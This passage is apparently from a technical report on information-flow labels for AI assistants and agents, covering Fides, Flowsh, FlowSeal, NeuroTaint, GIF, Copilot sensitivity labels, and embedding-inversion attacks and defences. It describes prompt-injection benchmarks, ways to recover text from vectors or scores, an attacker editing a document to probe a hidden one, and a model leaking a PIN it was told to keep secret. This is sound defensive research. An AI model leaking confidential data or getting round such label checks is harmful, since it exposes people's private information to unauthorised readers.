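At λ = 0.01, search lost 2 percent of its quality and the attack lost most of its success as measured by BLEU. But BLEU counts sequences of words, so it can miss individual words that the attack recovers. Feng and colleagues tested the same noise level on ten collections and found ROUGE-1 scores between 36 and 44 out of 100, so the attack still recovered many of the right words. The attack models in both studies had also been trained on vectors without noise, and an attacker who expects noise can train on noisy ones. Moderate noise affected Zero2Text less. On medical abstracts, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 36 to 32, and to 18 at the strongest setting. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much the noise harmed search, so it is unclear whether a database could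 use that setting.

Rounding each number to 8 bits reduces search quality even less. In Seputis and colleagues' test on one collection of arguments, search quality stayed at 0.281 while BLEU fell from 59 to 19. But a rounded vector of 768 numbers can hold 6,144 bits, twelve times what is needed to encode a 32-token passage. BLEU probably fell because the attack model had not been trained on rounded vectors, and an attacker could round the training data in the same way.

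Feng and colleagues replace the document's vector with the vectors of ten questions that the document answers. The average ROUGE-1 score fell to 27, or 34 against an attacker who knew the method and combined several vectors. The change in search quality ranged from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.07. Averaging the ten vectors into one made search worse. But a language model writes the questions from the document, and together they contained between 48 and 80 percent of the document's tokens, so the questions also need the document's label.

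Other defences apply a secret transformation. Multiplying all vectors by a secret number gives no protection, as Feng and colleagues point out, because an attacker can scale every vector back to length 1. A secret rotation preserves all similarities, so it does not reduce search quality. But it also preserves the pattern that vec2vec relies on, so an attacker can treat the rotated vectors as the output of another unknown model. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) tests learned transformations, which lowered a score for matching words in order from 77 to about 20. Search quality fell by about 1 percent, measured by counting relevant documents anywhere in the first 300 results, but the loss might be larger for an assistant that reads only the first ten.

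Encryption is a better-founded defense. When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted 500 deleted vectors and discarded the key, vec2text recovered nothing. Encrypting a live index doesn't change its search results, but an ordinary database must decrypt the vectors to compare them, so whoever controls the running server can still read them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing similarities on encrypted numbers, and private information retrieval lets a user fetch a record without revealing to the server which one. In principle, both can leave the ranking unchanged, but they take a lot of computing time.

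### The label of a vector and of its products

An encrypted vector may have a public label, because breaking good encryption is infeasible without the key. The key must be restricted instead, and a single key for chunks of A, B and P needs the label {Alice}. Noise, rounding and secret transformations, as tested here, offer no comparable guarantee. Particular attacks on them failed, but that doesn't limit what a better attack could recover, and anyone who copies a vector today can keep it until better attacks exist. An unencrypted embedding should therefore have the same label as its text. Elaasar and Lopes likewise recommend access controls and retention rules that match those of the source text.

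Averages need the join of everything that went into them. Suppose a system describes a project by the average m of two vectors, a from document A and b from document B. Bob may read A, so he can compute a with the same embedding model, and then

b = 2m − a.

Scaling m to length 1 doesn't help if a and b also have length 1, because b is then the mirror image of a on the other side of m:

b = 2(m · a)m − a.

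The average of thousands of documents' embeddings reveals much less about each document than its own embedding does, but releasing that average to people who aren't allowed to read all the documents is still a declassification.

A similarity score depends on both vectors, so its label is the join of the question's label and the chunk's. A single score reveals little. But if Bob can choose his questions and see their exact scores against b, each score gives him one linear equation in the numbers of b, and 1,536 suitable questions determine them all. He can also use the scores directly to improve his guesses at the text. Permission filters keep such scores out of search results, but the scores may still appear in logs or in a report on near-duplicate files.

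A nearest-neighbour list omits the scores but still reveals how some of them compare. Its label must cover every chunk searched, including those not on the list, because a change in any of them could have changed the result. If a system searches the whole collection for documents related to A, the resulting list has the label {Alice} even when B isn't on it. Bob needs a separate list, computed from A and P alone.

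## Summaries and other text a model writes

A chunk or an embedding usually takes its label from one passage. A summary is harder to label because the model writes new sentences, and nothing in the text shows which source each phrase came from. A system can compare the text with the confidential documents, or record what the model received and label the text accordingly.

### Why comparing text fails

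Comparison works only while the wording survives. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, use the term semantic laundering for the loss of a label through rewording. Let T(t) be the set of restrictions on a text t, and let φ be a step in which a language model summarizes, paraphrases or translates it. Laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

which means that the output has fewer restrictions than the input although the meaning is still there. In their example, a secrecy agreement covers a project with the code name Titan. The log entry "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" in one rewriting and "Improved login security" in the next. A filter that looks for the word "Titan" stops only the first version. A filter strict enough to stop the last one would also stop a great deal of harmless text, since any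 software company might publish that phrase.

It is debatable whether the last version still means the same as the first. A customer who reads it learns that logging in has become safer, but nothing about Titan. Releasing it may be acceptable, but that is a declassification decision, and the person or program making it needs to know where the sentence came from. A better model doesn't remove the problem, because the model that drafts the customer email may have no access to the fact that Titan is secret.

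Wu and Gong therefore attach restrictions to the source records. Each message between two agents carries a signed token that refers to its sources, and a message with several sources carries all their restrictions. They tested this on 200 invented scenarios, of which 160 broke a company rule. Their measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that are real violations) and recall R (the share of real violations that the system flags):

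F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The system scored 0.95, a filter that prompts a language model scored 0.85, and a rule-based filter scored 0.65. A detector that flagged all 200 scenarios would score 0.89, so these scores look better than they are. Wu and Gong also kept words such as "Confidential" out of the messages, which puts filters that read the text at a disadvantage. The more informative result is their own system's drop to 0.53 when they removed the tokens.

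### The join of everything in the context

Since a system can't tell which inputs a model used, the output takes the join of the labels of everything in the model's context, including the question, the retrieved passages, earlier messages and the descriptions of available tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default rule. Paraphrasing doesn't change the label, because the rule doesn't examine the output. "Improved login security" keeps Titan's label because the log entry was in the context.

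The rule fits well with filtered retrieval. If Alice's assistant searches only documents that Alice may read, she belongs to every document's label and to their join, so she can always see the answer to her own question. The answer's label matters when she wants to forward the answer, or when the assistant posts or saves it.

The number of people who may receive it falls quickly as sources are added. Suppose a colleague may read each source with probability p, independently of the others. The colleague may then read a summary of n sources with probability pⁿ. For ten sources and p = 1/2,

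(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in a thousand. In a company of 1,000 people, such a summary would have about one permitted reader besides Alice.

| Chance that a colleague may read a given source | 5 sources | 10 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Permissions on real documents are correlated. Ten documents from one project folder often have the same readers, and those readers can also read a summary of them. Problems arise when a search covers many folders, because a single passage restricted to Alice makes the whole summary readable only by her, even if the other nine documents are open. Some methods try to avoid this by dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence on the output.

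### Fides, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the join rule to AI agents in a system called Fides. The model in such an agent acts only by writing requests, for example to open a file or send an email. An ordinary program executes each request and adds the result to the conversation. In Fides, this program also keeps a label for every message and for the conversation as a whole.

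The model's reply gets the label of the conversation the model received. A tool's result, and anything the tool changed, gets the join of the labels of the request, its arguments and all the data the tool read. Before a tool sends data, the program checks that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to summarize P, A and B and send the summary to Bob. In the simplest version of the system, the labels develop like this:

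| Step | Label of the new message | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | everyone | everyone |
| The file tool returns P | everyone | everyone |
| The file tool returns A | {Alice, Bob} | {Alice, Bob} |
| The model requests B | {Alice, Bob} | {Alice, Bob} |
| The file tool returns B | {Alice} | {Alice} |
| The model writes a summary and requests an email to Bob | {Alice} | {Alice} |

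The program refuses the last request because Bob is not in {Alice}. It would have allowed an email to Bob about P and A if the model had written it before opening B. The request for B already has A's label, since the model had read A when it wrote the request. This makes no difference for an internal file tool, but the program would refuse a web search at that point, because the search terms might reveal something from A to an outside company.

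After the refusal the conversation stays at {Alice}, so the assistant can't even send Carol a sentence from P.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. It guarantees that confidential data does not affect public data along any fixed sequence of actions, but an observer may still learn something from which sequence the agent followed. Suppose the assistant edits a public calendar entry only if A mentions a merger. The edit gives the entry A's label, so Carol can no longer see it. Without an edit, the entry stays public, so Carol can tell whether A mentions a merger. This is the same leak as in Fenton's program. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent to change public data once it might have read confidential data.

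### Hiding text from the planning model

The full version of Fides keeps restricted text out of the main conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the name in later tool requests, and the program fills in the content and checks its label just before the tool runs.

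To summarize hidden text, the planning model sends an instruction and the variable names to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The program stores the result in a new variable. With A and B, the sequence is:

1. The file tool returns A and B, and the program stores them as variables 1 and 2.
2. The planning model asks the isolated model to compare variables 1 and 2.
3. The program stores the comparison as variable 3 with the label {Alice}.
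4. The planning model requests an email of variable 3 to Alice, which the program allows. It would refuse the same email to Bob.

The comparison is as restricted as before, but the conversation remains public, so the assistant can still search the web or write to Carol about P.

This breaks down when the next step depends on the hidden text. If Alice says "book a meeting with Carol if A mentions a merger", the planning model has to find out whether it does. It can open the variable, which raises the label of the conversation to A's. Or it can ask the isolated model for an answer from a fixed list, and software then prevents the isolated model from producing anything else. An answer from k options reveals at most

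log₂ k bits,

which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and 3 bits for a choice among eight. Fides adds the type of the answer to its label, so a company can write a policy that releases yes-or-no answers but not free text. Such a policy is a declassification with a known limit.

The limit applies to each call separately, so m calls can reveal up to m log₂ k bits in total. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find one salary among a million possible values by halving the range each time. The labels in Fides do not track this total. Joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, so a conversation with twenty yes-or-no answers has the same label as a conversation with one. Limiting the total would require a separate counter. A bit count also does not measure importance, since the only secret in the document may be whether A mentions a merger, which one bit can reveal.

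### How many tasks still succeed

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in four settings, using the 2024 model GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
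| Fides with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the checks rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

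We can learn little about confidentiality from these figures. AgentDojo measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In the tests, Fides created variables only for untrusted text, never because of a list of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues also left out answers chosen from fixed lists, since few of the tasks needed them.

Kolluri and colleagues improved on Fides by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so that it could avoid requests that the program would refuse. With the model o3-mini and no human approvals, their agent completed 59.1 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, against 50.1 percent for Fides and 35.5 percent for a plain agent with label checks. A user can also mark a piece of untrusted text as trusted, and that approval covers every later action based on the text. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar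 option for declassification. They argue that whether it is appropriate to release confidential data depends on the situation, so the user should approve each release separately.

*Flowsh* tests label tracking with a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 office and research tasks with three runs each. Here approvals are part of the measurement:

| System | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed run | Completed without approvals |
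|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% |

The permissive sandbox completes so many tasks without approvals because it blocks nothing, and every simulated attack on it succeeded. Flowsh stopped all of them. It also does better than a system that labels only the context, because it observes which files and network addresses each command uses, whereas the simpler system treats the output of every command as untrusted and secret.

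Flowsh completed all 15 runs that used confidential but trusted data without any approvals. This result depends on the test's policy, which lets an agent send data to anyone as long as all its inputs are trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. The agent could therefore send the comparison of A and B to Bob if both documents counted as trusted. When the data was confidential and some of it was untrusted, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 with them. A company that wants to prevent its own staff from oversharing would have to remove the exception for trusted inputs and should expect more approval requests.

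*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter design. The planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through it. Like Denning's compiler, the checker examines both branches of an if statement, so it also covers the control flow that Fides leaves out. Turning the checks on reduced completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on a version in which later requests build on earlier ones. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to rules about untrusted data, so their figures don't isolate the effect of confidentiality rules either.

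*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant that holds private records and deals with outsiders who try to obtain them. Each record has a label naming its owner, and a program outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items leaked, depending on the attack. The assistant completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, against 75.9 percent with the best defence that relies on instructions to the model. The difference is small, but FlowSeal depends on a less certain step, in which a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records to help decide whether to release it. This model can overlook a paraphrase.

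### Checking the text afterward

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) return to comparing text, with better tools than a keyword filter. Their program, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished run and looks for signs that a marked source influenced a later action. It searches for planted markers and shared wording, then compares embeddings of the whole source and of its parts. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral. This last test can detect an implicit flow.

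Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Information from the source reaches the action in half of the scenarios.

| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Flows detected, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Fides appears to do no better than chance on the benchmark, which counts a false alarm when Fides flags an agent that read a marked source and later acted without using it. The join rule is meant to flag these cases, because Fides runs before the action and can't determine what the model used. NeuroTaint examines the text after the action, when an email with confidential content has already been sent, so its higher score does not make it a substitute for Fides.

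The 92 flows that Fides missed are more serious, because a conservative rule should miss nothing. Some crossed between sessions or worked through control flow, both of which are outside Fides's stated scope. But 40 of the 92 come from four frameworks in which Fides flagged nothing, harmful or harmless. That looks more like a problem with how the test connected Fides to those frameworks than a failure to follow paraphrased text.

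NeuroTaint has the weakness of every method that compares content. It found all 60 flows that left a planted marker or shared wording, but only 75 of the 85 that it had to recognize by meaning. Most of the ten it missed had passed through several rounds of rewriting, as in the Titan example.

### Summaries that return from memory

Many assistants save notes and use them in later conversations. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant reads a confidential revenue forecast and stores a note about it. Three days later the user asks for an operations report, and the assistant copies the figure from the note into the report. If the memory holds only text, nothing in the second session shows that the figure was confidential. A tracker that starts each session with an empty record loses the confidentiality label, even if it tracked the data correctly in the first session.

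The remedy is to store the label with the note and restore it on retrieval. NeuroTaint does this for its audits. Girrens and Wang's system stores each result with its label and a short description. When the planning model looks for earlier results, it sees the description but not the content. The description can't reveal the content because the planning model wrote it before any tool had run. With label checks on, later requests retrieved an earlier result in 89.9 percent of cases where they needed one that was available.

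Flowsh stores labels in the file system as attributes of each file, so they survive a restart and apply whichever path is used to reach the file. A file without a label gets a default, for example that only the user may read it. When a command changes a file, the new label is the join of the old one and the command's label. This is safe, but it makes a single file a poor way to store an agent's memory. Once the file contains a note about A and a note about B, its label is {Alice}, and Bob can't receive even the part about A. Storing each note separately avoids this.

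A stored list of readers can also go out of date, like the permissions copied into a search index. If the label named the sources instead, the system could look up who can currently read them each time someone uses the note. Wu and Gong's tokens similarly contain references to source records. The receiving department asks the source's department whether a use is allowed and gets only a yes or no.

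### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, creates new content from labeled files, the content inherits their sensitivity label. A company defines these labels, such as "Confidential", ranks them by priority, and can add encryption that limits who may open a file. If the source files have different labels, the new content gets the one with the highest priority.

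A ranking is a very simple lattice in which one of any two labels always ranks higher. It can't express the intersection of two groups of readers. Suppose A has the label "Finance", which admits Alice and Bob, and B has the higher-ranking label "Legal", which admits Alice and Carol. A document based on both gets "Legal", so Carol can read material from A. The join of the two labels would admit only Alice. Microsoft's rule gives the right result when each label admits a subset of the people the label below it admits, but companies with separate departments often need labels that don't nest this way.

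Other parts of the design are cautious. According to Microsoft, an inherited label replaces a lower label that a user chose by hand, but not a higher one. Copilot does not insert the text if it can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination file is read-only. But inheritance does not work when the author of an encrypted file picked the permitted readers individually, and Microsoft warns that new items get no automatic protection when a company uses encryption without a sensitivity label.

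Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* adds that labels do not apply directly to prompts and responses, and that output labeling varies by app. For transcripts, recordings and notes of Teams meetings, Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced that inheritance would arrive only in May and June 2026, and administrators have to turn it on. Companies that build their own agents must choose a labeling rule. Microsoft's guidance warns that without one, separate development teams will label the same kind of summary differently.

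Companies can also stop Copilot from using a document. Copilot can't summarize an encrypted file that lacks a usage right called EXTRACT. Another label setting stops it from processing a file's content, but administrators can configure that setting only through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, not in the usual web portal, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

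Such a block failed in early 2026, even though the emails involved were correctly labeled. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that Copilot Chat summarized emails marked confidential even where a company's data loss prevention rules should have excluded them. Microsoft confirmed the problem, which it had detected on January 21. The bug affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, which hold a user's own mail, so it did not in itself show one employee's messages to another. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the bug to an error in the code. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were not affected and that Microsoft has deployed a fix.

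## Dropping the labels of inputs that did not matter

Suppose Alice's assistant opens A, B and P and then writes a summary that draws only on A and P. The join rule still gives the summary the label {Alice}. If the system could show that B did not influence the summary, it could label the summary {Alice, Bob}, and Alice could send it to Bob. Researchers have tried to show this by rerunning the model without the input and by taking measurements inside the model. Dropping a label by mistake can release confidential data, whereas keeping an unnecessary one inconveniences people.

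### How often an input goes unused

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, studied calls to language models in open-source Python programs. Such a program builds its prompt from a template with gaps, which it fills with data such as a user's question or a document. The study treats each filled gap as one input and asks what became of it in the output. Three language models sorted 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs into 25 categories, most of which belong to one of five levels:

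| What survives of the input | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | A phrase from the question reappears in the answer |
| Meaning | A request to fix a login bug comes back in other words |
| Main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| A signal | A product review becomes the rating 4 |
| Nothing | The output shows no trace of the input |

Seven percent of the inputs had no detectable effect on the output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, later put the share at 12 to 14 percent, depending on the model, for calls from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. The join rule was therefore right for about seven in eight of those inputs. The share of unused inputs could be higher for an assistant that retrieves ten passages to answer a question that needs two.

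Even then, dropping a label helps Bob only if no other document excludes him. If one restricted document excludes him and 13 percent of inputs go unused, the chance that the system can rightly drop that document's label is 13 percent. With two such documents, the chance that it can drop both labels is under 2 percent, assuming that the documents go unused independently.

The taxonomy also helped in a search for security flaws, where the task was to decide whether an attacker's input could pass through the model and reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Assuming that every input gets through gave an F1 of 47.5 percent, while combining the taxonomy with an analysis of the surrounding code gave 81.7 percent. But the category "Ignored" applied to only 30 of the 353 cases, so most of the gain probably came from the code analysis.

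### Searching for documents that suffice

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a less restrictive label whose documents alone support nearly the same answer. Let x be the question, C the documents the model received and y its answer. For a candidate label L, let C_L be the documents in C whose labels are no more restrictive than L. The system computes the perplexity of the existing answer with both sets of documents and accepts L if

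perplexity(y | x, C_L) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ.

The operator chooses the tolerance λ. A small difference means the model would have been almost as likely to produce the same answer without the more restricted documents.

Suppose Alice asks for a launch date that appears only in A, and λ is 0.2. With invented perplexities, the search might go like this:

| Candidate label | Documents | Perplexity of the first answer | Accepted? |
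|---|---|---|---|
| {Alice} | A, B, P | 1.5 | starting point |
| {Alice, Bob} | A, P | 1.6 | yes |
| everyone | P | 4.0 | no |
| {Alice, Carol} | B, P | 3.8 | no |

The search starts from the join and tries the labels just below it, continuing downward only from labels it accepts. It rejects {Alice, Carol} and accepts {Alice, Bob}, so it then tries "everyone". It rejects that label, so the result is {Alice, Bob}. The model then answers the question again with only A and P in its input, and the system returns this second answer with the new label.

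If B also contained the date, the search would find both {Alice, Bob} and {Alice, Carol}. Neither is less restrictive than the other, so the application has to choose between them. The search is certain to find every suitable label only if adding documents never makes an answer less likely, but irrelevant text sometimes does. The search can also be slow, because fourteen documents with unrelated labels have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations, although it usually visits only a few of them.

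Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this search is unnecessary when the audience is known in advance, because the system can then retrieve only what that audience may read. The search is useful when nobody knows who will receive the answer, as with an email that someone may forward or a stored answer that the system may reuse for other people.

### Why the model has to run again

The first answer may contain traces of B, because the model wrote it with B in its input. The perplexity test doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that A and P could have led to the same text. Keeping that answer and changing only its label would take less computation, but it would leave any traces of B in place.

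Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) show how much such traces can reveal in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it to keep the PIN secret and asked for ten random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number differing from it in one digit. Then they put each possible PIN into the same instructions and calculated how likely the model was to produce the remaining lists. With about 20 lists, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from 10,000 possibilities, and 36 of the 50 were among the top five candidates.

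A PIN contains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so recovering one exactly from 20 lists requires an average of about 0.7 bits per list. The attacker needs the model's weights, a close approximation of the prompt, and outputs that can vary. When the model had to list numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and revealed nothing. In smaller tests with two other models, the attack recovered one of six PINs from one model and none of six from the other.

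The effect also occurs in text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word and wrote stories that never contained it. Another model could still identify which of two stories came from a writer given a particular secret word, even when the writer had been told to avoid the word.

Keeping the first answer is especially dangerous if the system tests one document at a time. Suppose A and B both contain the launch date. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the system would drop both labels and publish a date that appears only in confidential documents. In the Sightline study, Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of an input to a prompt. The removal test then ranked the used input above an unused one in only 54 to 69 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this error by testing the whole set of remaining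 documents and then answering from that set.

### How well the search finds the right label

Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the search on invented personal records. They spread identity numbers and dates of birth over 128 documents, each with its own label, and wrote 64 questions that several combinations of documents could answer. With 14 documents in the input, the search found the exact set of labels for 85.94 percent of the questions with both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. Asking the models which documents they had used worked for only 1.59 and 12.70 percent, respectively. The search scored the correct answers supplied with the data, which is easier than scoring the model's own answers.

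A second test used 240 pairs of news articles, each with one reliable and one unreliable article, and 3,465 questions. The labels concern trustworthiness, but the search uses only their order, so the results are also relevant to confidentiality. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of the questions.

| | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible improvements that the search found | 56.72% | 39.26% |
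| Improved labels that left out a needed document | 22.73% | 18.59% |
| Possible improvements found, with ordinary retrieval | 49.77% | 39.88% |
| Improved labels that left out a needed document, with ordinary retrieval | 30.30% | 26.08% |

An error of the second kind makes the final answer worse, but it doesn't put text from the missing document into that answer, because the model's input in the second run doesn't include the document. In a small test of 40 assistant conversations, answering without a needed document lowered a similarity score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

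The results depend heavily on λ. Siddiqui and colleagues found the best value by trying many, and it was considerably higher for the news articles than for the invented records. A company would need labeled examples of its own to set λ.

### The choice of label can leak

Siddiqui and colleagues state that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label, even if an attacker has planted text in the documents. This is true of the second run alone, but the search that chose the label had access to every document.

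Suppose the assistant posts an answer on a page Bob can read whenever the answer's label includes him. Alice asks for a project's budget, which is listed in A as 2 million. If B doesn't mention the budget, the search arrives at {Alice, Bob} and the answer appears on the page. If B contains a corrected figure of 3 million, the first answer relies on B, so the label stays {Alice} and nothing appears. Bob can infer from the missing answer that B contains something relevant. The system violates noninterference because a change in B affects what Bob sees.

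The algorithm implies a bound on this leak, although Siddiqui and colleagues do not report one. If the question and the documents that Bob may read are held fixed, the text of any answer he receives depends on B only through the chosen label, so he can't learn more about B than the label conveys. As with the fixed lists of answers in Fides, a choice among k possible labels conveys at most log₂ k bits, and the total grows with every question. With A, B and P there are four possible labels, so the limit is 2 bits per question. With 14 documents that all have unrelated labels, it is 14 bits, enough to encode a PIN.

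Bob can also provoke the leak, because he is allowed to edit A. He writes a guess at B's figure into A and waits for Alice to ask again, so he can test one guess per question. If the guess is right, A and P support the answer and the page shows it. Otherwise, the answer probably relies on B and stays hidden.

*On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where changes of label can carry secrets. Its main example works like Fenton's program. Where programs may inspect labels, a shorter program can leak the secret by raising a variable's label only if the secret is true and then looking at the label. The paper's remedy is a "label on the label", which determines who may know what the label is. Once a program has read a secret, it may no longer change a label that people without access to the secret can see.

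Other remedies are stricter or more elaborate. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) discusses a rule that stops a program about to raise a public variable's label under a secret condition, and notes that it also stops some harmless programs. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) protects each label with the label itself. *Beyond Labels*, by Kozyri, Schneider and colleagues, allows chains in which each label is protected by another, and assumes an observer who sees every update.

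In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the search computes the label {Alice, Bob} from A, B and P, so that label must itself be labeled {Alice}. Protecting it with {Alice, Bob} would be too weak, because B influenced the choice. Strictly, the system may tell only Alice which label the search found. Automatically sending the answer to Bob declassifies up to log₂ k bits, which a company could decide to accept and count. Shim and colleagues limit a similar leak in FlowSeal, whose checker reads the protected records but may return only "safe" or "blocked", so each verdict reveals at most one bit.

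The leak disappears if the system always gives Bob the answer based on A and P, whether or not B would have changed it. Secure multi-execution, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues compare with their own, works this way. It runs a program once per security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level. Bob would then sometimes get the outdated figure of 2 million, but he couldn't tell that it was outdated.

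### Measuring flow with small disturbances

*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence inside the model. A language model first turns every input token into a list of numbers. GIF measures how a slight change to the numbers for one stretch of the input, such as a name or a paragraph, would affect the next output token.

Let U be random noise with variance τ added to each of those numbers while the rest of the prompt stays the same, and let Y be the next token. GIF defines the flow from that stretch of text to the output as the mutual information I(U; Y), the number of bits that someone who sees the token learns about the noise. If the noise never affects the token, the flow is zero.

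Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's behavior over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves the same way for very small changes:

output = AU + N.

The matrix A describes how strongly each small change in the input moves the next-token probabilities, and N is standard Gaussian noise. The information that passes through this channel has an exact formula:

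½ log det(I + τAAᵀ).

Here I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. If λ₁, λ₂, … now stand for the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, the formula becomes

½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …].

Each eigenvalue measures the response to changes in one direction. The sum is large when many kinds of change in the input visibly affect the next token.

Štorek and colleagues proved the following bound and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs:

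I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) + o(τ), as τ approaches 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the given prompt, and it covers only very small changes to the numbers and a single next token. Replacing B with a different document is a large change, so the theorem doesn't establish noninterference. The practical system estimates the sum of the eigenvalues with random probes, since the exact calculation would need thousands of passes through the model. The Lean proof assumes that this estimator is accurate.

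In the experiments, GIF ranked the input tokens by their influence on each action of an AI agent. Štorek and colleagues then counted how many of the 50 most influential tokens came from an attacker's planted instruction or from private data. The table shows how often this count was higher for a run with a violation than for a run without one, averaged over six models, where guessing would give 0.50.

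| Test | GIF | Attention-based method |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB, prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM, leaks of private data in web tasks | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF's weakest result was on confidentiality. On AgentDAM, a simpler measure that considers only the chosen token's score reached 0.74, so the full calculation added little. GIF was more useful for reducing the number of tokens a language model needed to judge an action. Given only the one to three most influential passages, the model judged about as well as, or better than, it did with the whole log. It used 63 to 73 percent fewer tokens on the two injection tests with one passage, but only 19 to 24 percent fewer on AgentDAM.

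In one example, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out a home address. GIF gave the address a flow of zero, which Štorek and colleagues describe as certifying that nothing flowed. The PIN experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the random lists revealed the PIN even though they left it out.

### Confident answers hide their causes

Xu and colleagues identify a more basic problem with GIF and other gradient-based measures, which describe how an output responds to tiny changes in an input. If the model gives one next token a probability close to 1, such changes barely alter the probabilities, so the measure is close to zero even if the input determined the answer.

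They illustrate this with a model that has two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". Let the input be a single number u and the probability of "yes" be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)).

With one input number, AAᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, β²p(1 − p). Let β be 20:

| Input u | Probability of "yes" | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000008 |
| −1 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000008 |

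The measure is almost zero at u = 1 and u = −1, even though the input completely determines the answer at both, and is large only where the model is undecided. This is consistent with GIF's theorem, which is about small changes, because a small change around u = 1 has almost no effect. But someone deciding whether to drop B's label needs to know whether a different B could have led to a different answer.

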